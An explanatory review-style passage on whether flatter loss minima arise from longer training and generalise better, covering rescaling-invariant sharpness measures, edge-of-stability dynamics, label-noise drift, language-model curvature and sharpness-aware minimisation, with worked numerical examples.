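A weight of 4 may now move 16 times as far as a weight of 1/4. In the two-weight example with *ρ* = 0.1, the largest rise in loss is 0.011 at every point where *xy* = 1. Kwon and colleagues prove that rescaling individual weights never changes the score if it leaves the loss unchanged. In their experiments, the score's rank correlation with the training-test gap was 0.636, compared with 0.174 for ordinary worst-case sharpness.

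Keskar and colleagues' box has been described as a special case of adaptive sharpness, which is designed not to change under rescaling. This seems to contradict the finding that rescaling can change the sharpness measured with the box. The conflict comes from the "+ 1" in the formula for the box's size, which keeps the box nearly fixed when the weights are small. Adaptive sharpness also needs an added constant for numerical stability, but a much smaller one.

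Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiply the curvature by the size of the weights instead. For one layer whose weight matrix has rows *w*<sub>*s*</sub>, relative flatness is

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle \,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

where *H*<sub>*s,s′*</sub> holds the second derivatives with respect to rows *s* and *s′*. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter minimum. For the single weight *y* in the example, the curvature is *x*², so *κ* = *x*²*y*² = 1 at every solution.

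This measure comes with an explanation of why flatness might matter. Let *φ* be the features that a layer receives. Changing them by a matrix *A* has the same effect as changing the layer's weights:

$$w(\varphi + A\varphi) = (w + wA)\varphi$$

Low relative flatness therefore means that the loss hardly rises when the features of the training examples shift a little. If new examples resemble slightly shifted training examples and have the same labels, the network should do well on them too. Petzka and colleagues stress that both conditions are necessary. In their artificial data sets, the correlation between relative flatness and generalisation disappeared when nearby points no longer shared a label.

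Their worst-case bound is weak because it shrinks only as *n*<sup>−2/(4+*m*)</sup>, where *n* is the number of examples and *m* is now the number of features. With 100 features, halving the bound takes 2<sup>52</sup> times as many examples. They expect real data to behave much better than the worst case.

In linear regression, relative flatness reduces to the squared length of the weights times a constant, whereas the ordinary Hessian is the same for every solution. Correcting for rescaling thus makes the flatness measure depend on weight size, much as the PAC-Bayes bound does.

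Shoham and colleagues propose the soft rank, which roughly counts the directions whose curvature is large compared with the weight-decay coefficient *α*:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

With *α* = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.999 at (4, 1/4), although the trace of the Hessian differs eightfold. As *α* approaches zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling cannot change.

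Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi sharpness, which divides a layer's eigenvalues by their sum and measures how uneven they are. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so the score stays the same. But the score also ignores the overall level of curvature, which makes it very different from the original idea of flatness. A layer whose eigenvalues are all 1,000 scores the same as one whose eigenvalues are all 0.001.

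*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) gives a separate answer to the objection about coordinates. It shows that curvature stays the same if the rule for measuring distance changes along with the coordinates, much as a length stays the same when converted from metres to feet. This does not settle the two-weight example, because (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) are different points in the same coordinates.

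*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures distance by how much the predictions change. But the right measure of distance depends on the purpose. Shoham and colleagues note that a sharp minimum can be better when the goal is to estimate the weights themselves rather than make predictions, because it determines the weights more precisely.

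A measure isn't necessarily useful just because rescaling leaves it unchanged. The Fisher–Rao norm is unchanged by rescaling, which is why *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses it. But it had the weakest correlation with generalisation of the five measures that Petzka and colleagues compared on 110 trained networks.

### Recent criticism and repairs

Relative flatness is expensive to compute exactly, so researchers often use an upper limit for the last layer. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this substitute has a rescaling-like problem of its own. Let *W* be the last layer's weights, *h* its input and *p* the predicted probabilities:

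$$\lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,\bigl(1-\lVert p\rVert^2\bigr)$$

The probabilities depend only on differences between the classes' logits, so adding the same vector to every class's weights changes only ‖*W*‖. For example, with two classes and one feature, the weights (0, 2) and (−1, 1) give identical predictions, but the first pair's score is twice as high. Setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention, doubles the score on average compared with centring the weights on zero.

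Opazo corrects the score by subtracting the average row from every row before computing it. This makes little difference for trained networks that haven't been modified after training. In five image networks, the uncorrected score started 10% to 12% above the corrected one, and weight decay brought the two close together.

The flaw matters more when researchers train networks to raise or lower the score, as some have done to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo took pairs of networks with identical predictions and shifted the weights of one until its score was 100 times as high. After one update that included the uncorrected score, the largest difference in predicted probabilities between the paired image networks was at least 0.99. With the corrected score, the pairs still made almost identical predictions.

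The repaired score is still a loose substitute. On networks trained for modular addition, it was 103 to 108 times the exact relative flatness.

*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that transformers have richer symmetries than rescaling. In an attention layer, for example, two weight matrices act only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the layer's output unchanged. This mixes weights together instead of rescaling each one separately, and adaptive sharpness does not cancel its effect.

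None of these corrections removes the effect of confidence. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive the exact trace for a final convolutional layer followed by averaging and cross-entropy loss. For one example it is

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \lVert\bar{\varphi}\rVert^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where *φ̄* is the average input patch and *p<sub>j</sub>* the probability of class *j*. As the network becomes certain, every term in the sum approaches zero.

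Relative flatness has the same property. For two classes and one feature equal to 1, it is *β*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *β* is the difference between the two classes' weights. Raising *β* from 2 to 10 lowers this value from 0.42 to 0.0045. The classifier still makes the same decisions, but the minimum is more than 90 times flatter by a measure designed to be unaffected by rescaling.

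## Whether minima get flatter as training continues

The best-known measurements of curvature during training show it rising, whereas Hoffer and colleagues' account requires longer runs to end in flatter regions. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the whole training set at every step and tracked sharpness, measured as the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Sharpness rose for most of training, which they call progressive sharpening. When it reached about 2 divided by the learning rate, it stayed there, at what they call the edge of stability.

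### Why sharpness stops at 2/*η*

The condition that limits the learning rate in large-batch training also limits the curvature at a given learning rate. On a quadratic loss with curvature *λ*, each update at learning rate *η* multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − *ηλ*, so training is stable only where *λ* is below 2/*η*. With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, and ten updates reduce the weight's distance from the minimum to about a tenth of its original value. A rate of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2, and ten updates increase the distance about sixfold.

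On a true quadratic, training with sharpness above the threshold would diverge. Cohen and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once sharpness passed 200, the weights swung back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, and after about 215 updates the loss spiked. But training recovered, and the loss continued to fall unevenly while sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold.

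Another run shows that the learning rate was limiting sharpness. Cutting the rate after 6,000 updates raised the threshold from 200 to 300. Sharpness began to climb at once and stopped only at the new threshold. This fits Yano and colleagues' finding that language models were two to three times as sharp after their learning rate had decayed.

When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a numerical method that approximates infinitely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent could follow that path only at a learning rate below 0.0009, which would take at least 16,622 updates. At a rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 updates and the stability threshold for sharpness was 12.5, so the longer run is much sharper in this comparison.

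Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on small data sets, and sharpness sometimes falls at the very start of training. Momentum raises the threshold, to 3.8/*η* for standard momentum with a coefficient of 0.9. With small batches, sharpness may not settle at a predictable value, though higher learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues do not know why sharpening happens, or whether the sharper solutions differ in any way that matters.

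Training can also increase sharpness and still end at a minimum no sharper than the alternatives. In the two-weight example from the rescaling argument, with loss ½(*xy* − 1)², the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 0.99 at (0.1, 0.1). Gradient descent from there leads to (1, 1), where the eigenvalue is 2, and no other solution has a lower value.

In *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, Marion and Chizat (2024) prove a general version for networks without nonlinearities such as ReLU. If the starting weights are small and the steps infinitely small, sharpness ends within a constant factor of the lowest value any solution can have. The factor depends mainly on the data, not on the network's width or depth. The result holds without noise, and all the solutions it compares make identical predictions.

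### The late fall with cross-entropy loss

Progressive sharpening has an important exception. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness typically falls near the end of training. To explain this, Cohen and colleagues split the Hessian into two factors. For two classes it is approximately

$$H \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(1-p_n)\,\nabla h_n \nabla h_n^{\top}$$

where *p<sub>n</sub>* is the probability the network gives to the correct answer on example *n*, and ∇*h<sub>n</sub>* is the gradient of its raw output with respect to the weights.

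The first factor depends only on the network's confidence and, as in relative flatness, shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 100%. Longer training shrinks it because the weights keep growing after the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, and this growth raises confidence. The second factor describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights.

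Cohen and colleagues tracked both factors while a network learned to tell aeroplanes from cars. Near the end of training, sharpness fell, but the largest eigenvalue of the second factor alone kept rising. So the network's outputs were becoming more sensitive to the weights while the loss became flatter. The same effect appeared in the one-weight loss exp(−*w*), where curvature fell a thousandfold and no prediction changed.

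Squared error has a constant in place of the confidence factor, and the late fall in sharpness disappears. When Cohen and colleagues trained the same small network with squared error at a very low learning rate, sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose until the end of training.

In a cross-entropy run, the loss around the weights will therefore probably be flatter after 2,000 epochs than after 200. That alone is poor evidence that the weights have moved to a better kind of minimum.

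### Drift along the valley floor

The claim also has theoretical support from a different mechanism, which starts once the training loss has reached its lowest value. A large network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so the solutions that fit the data perfectly can form a connected surface, like the floor of a valley. The loss is the same all along the floor, but the sides are steeper in some places than in others. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc et al., 2019) showed that noise can move the weights along the floor towards places where the sides are less steep.

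Let *s* be the position along the floor, *u* the displacement up the side, and *λ*(*s*) the curvature of the side at that position:

$$L(s,u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(s)\,u^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda'(s)\,u^2$$

1. Noisy updates push the weights up the side, and the slope brings them back. They end up jittering around the floor at a typical distance proportional to √*η*, so *u*² is proportional to *η* on average.
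2. Away from the floor, the gradient has a small part that points along the valley. The second formula shows that gradient descent follows it towards lower curvature.
3. Because this part depends on *u*², it points the same way on both sides of the valley. The jitter cancels out over time and the drift does not.
4. Each update multiplies the gradient by *η*, so the drift per update is proportional to *η*². Nothing pushes the weights back along the floor.

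The weights therefore need a number of updates proportional to 1/*η*² to move a fixed distance. The first analysis covered only about 1/*η*<sup>1.6</sup> updates, during which the weights move a distance of about *η*<sup>0.4</sup>. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to the full 1/*η*². At a learning rate of 0.01, ignoring constants, the first analysis covers about 1,600 updates and the second about 10,000.

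Escaping into a different valley would take far longer. Li, Wang and Arora cite an estimate of at least exp(1/*η*) updates under general conditions, or about 10<sup>43</sup> at the same learning rate. Drift could therefore flatten minima during long training without the barrier crossings that Hoffer and colleagues had in mind, which later researchers had trouble finding.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions:

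- The loss must be smooth, which excludes ReLU units in the strict sense.
- The minima must form a smooth surface on which the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues never changes.
- The weights must start close enough to this surface for noiseless training to reach it.
- The learning rate must approach zero.

The kind of noise matters even more. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so that the noise is strongest in the directions of highest curvature, drift lowers the trace of the Hessian. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, drift favours a lower sum of the *logarithms* of the non-zero eigenvalues, which is closer to the volume measure of flatness. The weights then also wander at random along the floor. For other kinds of noise, there may be no fixed quantity that training lowers. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and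 Lee (2021) construct an example in which ordinary batch noise makes the weights cycle forever.

### Why label noise matters

With squared error, ordinary SGD stops moving the weights once it reaches a solution that fits every training example exactly. The gradient of each example is zero there, so every batch gradient is also zero and SGD has no noise.

Label noise keeps them moving. At each update, the training procedure adds a fresh random error to the correct answers. Under squared error, this produces noise whose covariance at a perfect solution is proportional to the Hessian, as the theorem needs. Damian and colleagues show that SGD then behaves as if it were minimising

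$$L(w) + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{M}\,R(w), \qquad R(w) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i \log\!\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{2}\right)$$

where *σ*² is the variance of the label noise, *M* is the batch size and *λ<sub>i</sub>* are the Hessian's eigenvalues. They prove that training comes close to a point where this combined loss is level, though not necessarily to the flattest solution. The learning rate no longer has to approach zero, but it must stay below the stability threshold by a fixed margin.

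For small learning rates, *R* is a quarter of the trace. Near the threshold, it penalises the largest eigenvalues much more heavily. At a learning rate of 0.01, an eigenvalue of 100 contributes 35 to *R*, compared with 25 under the quarter-trace rule, and an eigenvalue of 190 contributes 150, compared with 47.5. A high learning rate therefore both speeds up the drift and changes which kind of flatness it favours.

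### From (4, 1/4) to (1, 1)

The two-weight network makes the drift easy to follow. Let the target be 1 + *σ* or 1 − *σ*, chosen at random for each update, and let *e* be the output *xy* minus the target. One update is

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta e y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta e x$$

Squaring both lines and subtracting makes the middle terms cancel, which leaves an exact rule for the imbalance between the two weights:

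$$x^2 - y^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta^2 e^2)\,(x^2-y^2)$$

Without noise, *e* is zero at (4, 1/4), so the weights stay there however long training lasts. With label noise, *e*² averages about *σ*², and the imbalance shrinks roughly as exp(−*η*²*σ*²*t*). The table uses *η* = 0.01 and *σ* = 0.5, and gives the point on the valley floor around which the weights fluctuate.

| Updates | Weights (*x*, *y*) | Trace of the Hessian | Output for an input of 1 |
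|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.00, 0.25) | 16.1 | 1 |
| 40,000 | (2.46, 0.41) | 6.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | (1.36, 0.74) | 2.4 | 1 |
| 200,000 | (1.03, 0.97) | 2.0 | 1 |

Halving the learning rate would quadruple every nonzero number in the first column. The trace falls eightfold, and the last column never changes. Long training reaches the flattest minimum, as the theory predicts, but the model still computes exactly the same function as it did at the start.

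The rule for the imbalance also shows how the edge of stability limits sharpness. If the learning rate is too high for the weights to settle, they overshoot, *e* stays away from zero, and the imbalance shrinks without any label noise. Once the largest eigenvalue is below 2/*η*, the overshooting dies out and the flattening stops, whereas with label noise it would continue until the weights reached (1, 1).

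In simple problems like this one, training often stops with sharpness well below the threshold. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built another simple function to reproduce what happens in real networks, and proved why its sharpness ends only slightly below 2/*η*.

Weight decay can also lead to flatter solutions, without needing noise. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) trained a two-layer network on 100 examples of an artificial problem, using gradient descent with weight decay. The solution became flatter as training continued, although the procedure did not target flatness directly.

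With more weights, drift can also change the function. Li, Wang and Arora study a model with *d* inputs, of which only *κ* affect the answer. Its weights enter as squares, which gives it many perfect solutions. From almost any starting point, SGD with label noise finds the true rule from a number of examples proportional to *κ* log *d*, whereas ordinary gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number proportional to *d*. The flattest solution is also the right one here, but only because of the model's structure.

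### Starting from a bad minimum

Damian and colleagues tested the drift on a real network by starting it from solutions that generalised poorly. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or weight decay, and prepared two sets of weights that classified every training image correctly. They produced the first set with full-batch training, and it scored 76% on test images. For the second, they trained the network to memorise random labels before training it on the true ones, and these weights scored 48%.

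They then trained from each starting point with batches of 256, changing labels at random with a probability of 20%. The trace of the Hessian fell in both cases as test accuracy rose. From the first starting point, the network matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights, and from the second it came within one percentage point. Higher learning rates had a stronger effect, as the theory predicts. Momentum of 0.9, which in the theory makes the penalty on curvature ten times as strong, also improved the results.

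Growing confidence probably doesn't explain the falling trace in these runs. When a fifth of the labels may be wrong, the loss is lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of roughly 80%, and raising that probability further towards 100% would increase the loss.

The experiment supports the mechanism, but it also shows how much the mechanism depends on the noise. Damian and colleagues say that ordinary SGD would not move from these starting points, because both the gradient and the noise vanish there. With cross-entropy they never vanish, but they can become tiny. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, reused one of Damian and colleagues' poor minima and describe SGD as struggling to escape it at a learning rate of 0.001. They also note that, near a minimum of cross-entropy loss, the covariance of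 ordinary batch noise is already close to the Hessian. So when an image classifier fits its training set, the noise has the right covariance structure but is very weak.

### Language models after the loss has levelled off

Language models don't have this problem, because text is unpredictable. Even a model that predicts the exact probability of every word will often give a low probability to the word that appears, so single sentences still produce gradients. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian for such a model. Under assumptions like those of Li, Wang and Arora, it follows that training drifts towards a Hessian with a lower trace without artificial label noise, over a number of updates proportional to 1/*η*².

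To test this, they needed to know when a model had reached the lowest possible loss, so they generated artificial text from sources whose word probabilities they could calculate. One was a random grammar with 200 words, for which the lowest possible loss is 3.196. Another was a hidden Markov model, which produces each word from a hidden state that changes at random, and a third was a small existing language model. They trained new models to fill in missing words and kept training after the validation loss levelled off.

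They then tested the models on a different task, such as identifying which grammatical category produced part of a sentence. For most of these tests, they froze the trained model and fitted only a linear classifier to its internal features, so the score measures how useful those features are for the task.

Two SGD runs provide the direct evidence on whether minima get flatter over time. One used a 235-million-weight model on the grammar, and the other used a 67-million-weight model on the hidden Markov text. In both, the trace of the Hessian fell clearly after the validation loss had levelled off. Over the same period, accuracy on the second task rose by 1.6% for the grammar and 4.0% for the hidden Markov text.

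Liu and colleagues plot the traces from these runs as curves. The exact values they report come from other comparisons on the grammar, between models with nearly the same pre-training loss:

| Comparison | Model | Trace of the Hessian | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | ordinary | 8.01 | 55.7% |
| Training method | adversarial | 19.34 | 50.2% |
| Model size | smaller | 19.8 | 40.4% |
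| Model size | larger | 12.6 | 50.5% |

The adversarial method made the features less useful for the second task while keeping the pre-training loss low. Liu and colleagues treated each small model as a large one with duplicated or empty parts so that they could compare sizes fairly. The flatter model did better in both comparisons, but neither measures the effect of longer training.

The SGD runs are still the best evidence that extra training can flatten a minimum. A model whose probabilities are already right cannot lower its loss by becoming more confident, so the fall in the trace probably isn't the effect Cohen and colleagues found late in training.

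It is less certain that the drift in the theorem caused the flattening. The drift takes roughly 1/*η*² updates, which is a million at the learning rate of 0.001, and a larger batch slows it in proportion. If the SGD runs used batches of 4,096, as the main experiments did, the estimate rises to four billion updates. The main runs lasted upwards of 30,000 updates, far fewer than that. The estimate leaves out constants that could shorten the time a great deal, but with a gap this large, there may be other causes. One possibility is slow progress on the loss itself, which was close to its minimum but not exactly at it. A normally trained model with 235 million weights reached a loss of 3.204 on the grammar, 0.008 above the lowest possible value.

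### Curvature during large-scale pre-training

Measurements on larger language models are mixed. Calculating Hessian eigenvalues takes a lot of computation at that scale, so *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a substitute called critical sharpness, which needs fewer than ten passes of data through the model. Critical sharpness reproduces progressive sharpening and the edge of stability, and shows progressive sharpening in a model with seven billion weights.

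*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports the opposite for the first phase of pre-training. Sharpness starts extremely high, and the model then moves towards flatter regions. This would explain why language models need a warm-up, since only a low learning rate is stable when sharpness is very high. Runs that reached a high rate too quickly had spikes and plateaus in the loss. Smaller batches also led to wider regions.

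The two findings can both be right. Sharpness could fall while the model leaves its random starting point and rise later, and Cohen and colleagues saw brief early falls in some of their networks. But an early fall gives little support to "train longer", since even a short run would include it. The two findings may also rest on different measures of sharpness.

These results also don't show what would happen if a large model were trained far beyond the point where its loss levels off. Developers usually stop training before then, and many lower the learning rate at the end, which tends to increase sharpness.

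### When longer training flattens

Longer training leads to flatter minima under some conditions but not others. With full-batch training and squared error, sharpness usually rises to the stability threshold and stays there. With cross-entropy, sharpness usually falls once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, largely because the network grows more confident. When SGD runs at a constant learning rate and label noise or unpredictable text keeps the gradients noisy at the minimum, drift lowers the trace of the Hessian. In any of these cases, cutting the learning rate can let sharpness rise again.

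Where drift operates, it may be a better reason for Hoffer and colleagues' recipe than their random walk. The total drift is proportional to *η*²/*M* times the number of updates. The table compares the original small batch with one 32 times as large.

| Large-batch recipe | Learning rate | Updates | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate, equal epochs | 1 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 |
| Square-root rule, equal epochs | √32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
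| Square-root rule, equal updates | √32 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear rule, equal epochs | 32 | 1/32 | 1 |

The first recipe produced the large-batch gap, the second only narrowed it, and the third (Hoffer and colleagues) and fourth (Goyal and colleagues) closed it. Ranking the four recipes by total drift gives the correct order, but ranking them by number of updates does not.

It also fits the poor result of Iyer and colleagues' 10,000-epoch run at a very low learning rate. At the same batch size, drift depends on the sum of the squared learning rates, so that run would have drifted only 1% as far as the standard one. Matching the standard run's drift would have taken about a million epochs.

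These calculations apply a small-learning-rate theory to networks trained at high rates, mostly without label noise. They also cannot show that flattening caused the improvement. The sum of *η*²/*M* over a run also determines how far random movement would carry unconstrained weights, so any explanation based on accumulated noise would rank the four recipes in the same order.

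## Whether flatter minima generalise better

Flatter minima often generalise better when networks share an architecture, data set and form of regularisation, and differ only in settings such as batch size. When networks differ more widely, the relation weakens, disappears or reverses. Changing flatness in experiments does not reliably change accuracy. Theorists have proved that the flattest solutions generalise in some simple networks but can fail almost completely in others.

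### Correlations across many networks

The best-known evidence that flatter minima generalise better comes from Jiang and colleagues, who computed more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. Sharpness-based measures were among the best predictors of the training-test gap. Each measure was scored by how well it ranked pairs of networks that differed in one training setting. A score of 1 means it ranked every pair correctly, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

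Two of the measures combine sharpness with the size of the weights. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they scored 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ranked roughly 70% of pairs correctly. Removing weight size from the formulas barely changed the scores.

The learning rate can produce a correlation like this even if flatness has no effect on generalisation. In full-batch training, sharpness often settles near 2/*η*, so a high rate leads to a flatter minimum. A high rate may also improve accuracy for a reason unrelated to flatness, such as the order in which the network learns patterns. The figures in the table are made up.

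| Learning rate | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 93.2% |
| 0.01 | 180 | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 94.9% |

The flatter network is more accurate in four of the six pairs, which gives a score of 0.33. But at each learning rate, the sharper network is more accurate. Changing one setting at a time doesn't remove this problem when that setting is the learning rate.

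*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) tested newer settings, including transformers and the fine-tuning of pretrained models. Adaptive sharpness, which accounts for rescaling, did not correlate well with generalisation. It was more closely related to the learning rate, and a high learning rate helped generalisation in some settings and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

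Wen and colleagues, in their work on sharpness minimisation, attribute much of the weak correlation between flatness and generalisation to sharp networks that generalise well. If so, the narrower claim that flat networks do not generalise badly could still hold.

The relationship between flatness and generalisation also depends on which networks are compared. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares 240 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, learning rates and forms of regularisation. Flatter minima were associated with smaller training-test gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with data augmentation and a method that seeks flat minima.

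A measure that ranks training settings fairly well can also miss differences in test error between datasets. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, three image collections of increasing difficulty. Test error differed clearly between them and fell at different speeds as the training sets grew. But a measure based on PAC-Bayes theory, one of the two combined measures from Jiang and colleagues' comparison, gave nearly the same values for all three.

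Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set. The bound ranked the three collections correctly and fell as the error did. But it doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it cannot explain why longer training would help.

### Combining sharpness with complexity

Cheng and colleagues suspect that earlier combined measures did poorly because they used a fixed formula to combine sharpness and complexity into a single number. They keep the two separate by comparing pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that network nevertheless has the larger gap between test and training loss. Guessing would produce such contradictions in about 50% of pairs.

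They use four measures of sharpness, all of which allow for the size of each weight. Two describe curvature at the minimum: its sum over all directions and its value in the steepest direction. The other two are versions of these for a larger disturbance. For the sum, this version is based on the average rise in loss:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[L(w+\sigma\,|w|\odot\delta)\right]-L(w)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = 0.5$$

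Here *δ* is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own noise, so a typical weight changes by about half its size. They also use four measures of complexity: the length of the weight vector, the path norm, the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer's weights can stretch an input) and the "function norm" (the overall size of the network's raw outputs on a fixed set of examples). Pairing each sharpness measure with each complexity measure gives 16 pairs. The table gives contradiction rates for three of these pairs, using the summed versions of sharpness.

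| Networks | Curvature, weight length | Large disturbance, weight length | Large disturbance, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Wide ResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |

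The right pair of measures predicts the gap well in most of these settings, even when the networks have different architectures. The exception is the Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, where none of the 16 pairs that Cheng and colleagues tried worked well.

This is more encouraging for a broad idea of robustness than for flat minima in the usual sense. Without batch normalisation, curvature at the minimum often predicted generalisation no better than guessing. Disturbing weights by half their size takes the network far from its minimum, so the more successful measure describes a much larger region than curvature does.

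The low rates also cover only pairs on which both measures agree. The gap here is a difference in loss, which depends on confidence. If a network doubles all its raw outputs, its function norm doubles and its mistakes on test images add more to the loss, but it makes no additional mistakes. Some of the function norm's success may therefore come from predicting overconfidence rather than accuracy.

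### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness causes good generalisation, seeking flat minima during training should raise accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the best-known attempt to do this. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights, and move a fixed distance *r* uphill along it.
2. Compute the gradient again at that higher point, go back to the original weights, and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

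$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w_t + r\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert}\right)$$

The uphill point approximates the worst point within a distance *r* and takes little computation to find. The second gradient is small in a wide basin, where the weights hardly move, and large in a narrow one, where they keep moving. Each update needs two gradient calculations, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary SGD update.

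The two-weight network with loss ½(*xy* − 1)² shows how this flattens a minimum. Near the valley floor, one SAM update changes the imbalance between the weights by approximately

$$x^2-y^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-2\eta r^2)\,(x^2-y^2)$$

With *η* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.02% per update. In a run that starts next to (4, 1/4) and has no label noise, 10,000 updates reduce the trace of the Hessian from 16 to about 3. As with label noise, the flattening leaves the predictions almost unchanged.

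SAM often improves accuracy in real networks. *A Function-Centric Perspective* reports that it raised the accuracy of an unregularised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% to 79.4%. With data augmentation, SAM raised it from 88.6% to 90.8%. Some theory also supports SAM, because studies with a batch size of one show that it favours solutions with a low trace when the learning rate and *r* are small.

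But a gain from SAM doesn't prove that flatness caused it. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a good regulariser from a good explanation. Penalising the squared length of the weights often improves test accuracy, yet that length is a poor guide to generalisation across networks that can be rescaled. Penalising sharpness could likewise help by changing something other than flatness. Wen and colleagues cite work showing that SAM also leads to simpler internal features, with fewer independent directions, which could improve accuracy by themselves.

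Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) tested the causal claim more directly in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They changed several training settings and tracked both the largest eigenvalue and test performance:

- SAM and higher learning rates lowered the eigenvalue at every batch size, but their benefit for generalisation could vanish at large batch sizes.
- Raising the batch size and the learning rate together changed the eigenvalue without affecting generalisation.
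- Very strong dropout lowered the eigenvalue and made generalisation worse.
- Batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

The benefit of a low largest Hessian eigenvalue depends heavily on how training achieved it, which suggests that a low value is not enough to improve generalisation. Defenders of flatness can fairly object that this eigenvalue is the wrong measure, since it describes only the direction of sharpest curvature. But rejecting it means giving up the measure used in much of the work on sharpness and learning rates.

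### Better networks at sharper minima

More surprisingly, *A Function-Centric Perspective* found that regularised networks often ended at sharper minima than unregularised ones and also did better. Its experiments used ten starting points, with the same initial weights and data order for every training method. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher scores in the last two columns mean sharper minima, and rescaling layers should not affect either measure.

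| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 100% | 72.0% | 35 | 0.032 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 | 0.107 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 | 0.065 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The best network was also the sharpest. SAM raised both sharpness scores, with and without augmentation. A third measure, the average change in loss under small random weight perturbations, rose when SAM was used alone but fell slightly when it was added to augmentation.

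The paper reconciles this with SAM's purpose by noting that SAM protects against one particular uphill move and does not guarantee a low score on every measure of sharpness. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, SAM lowered sharpness a little and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, as the original account would predict.

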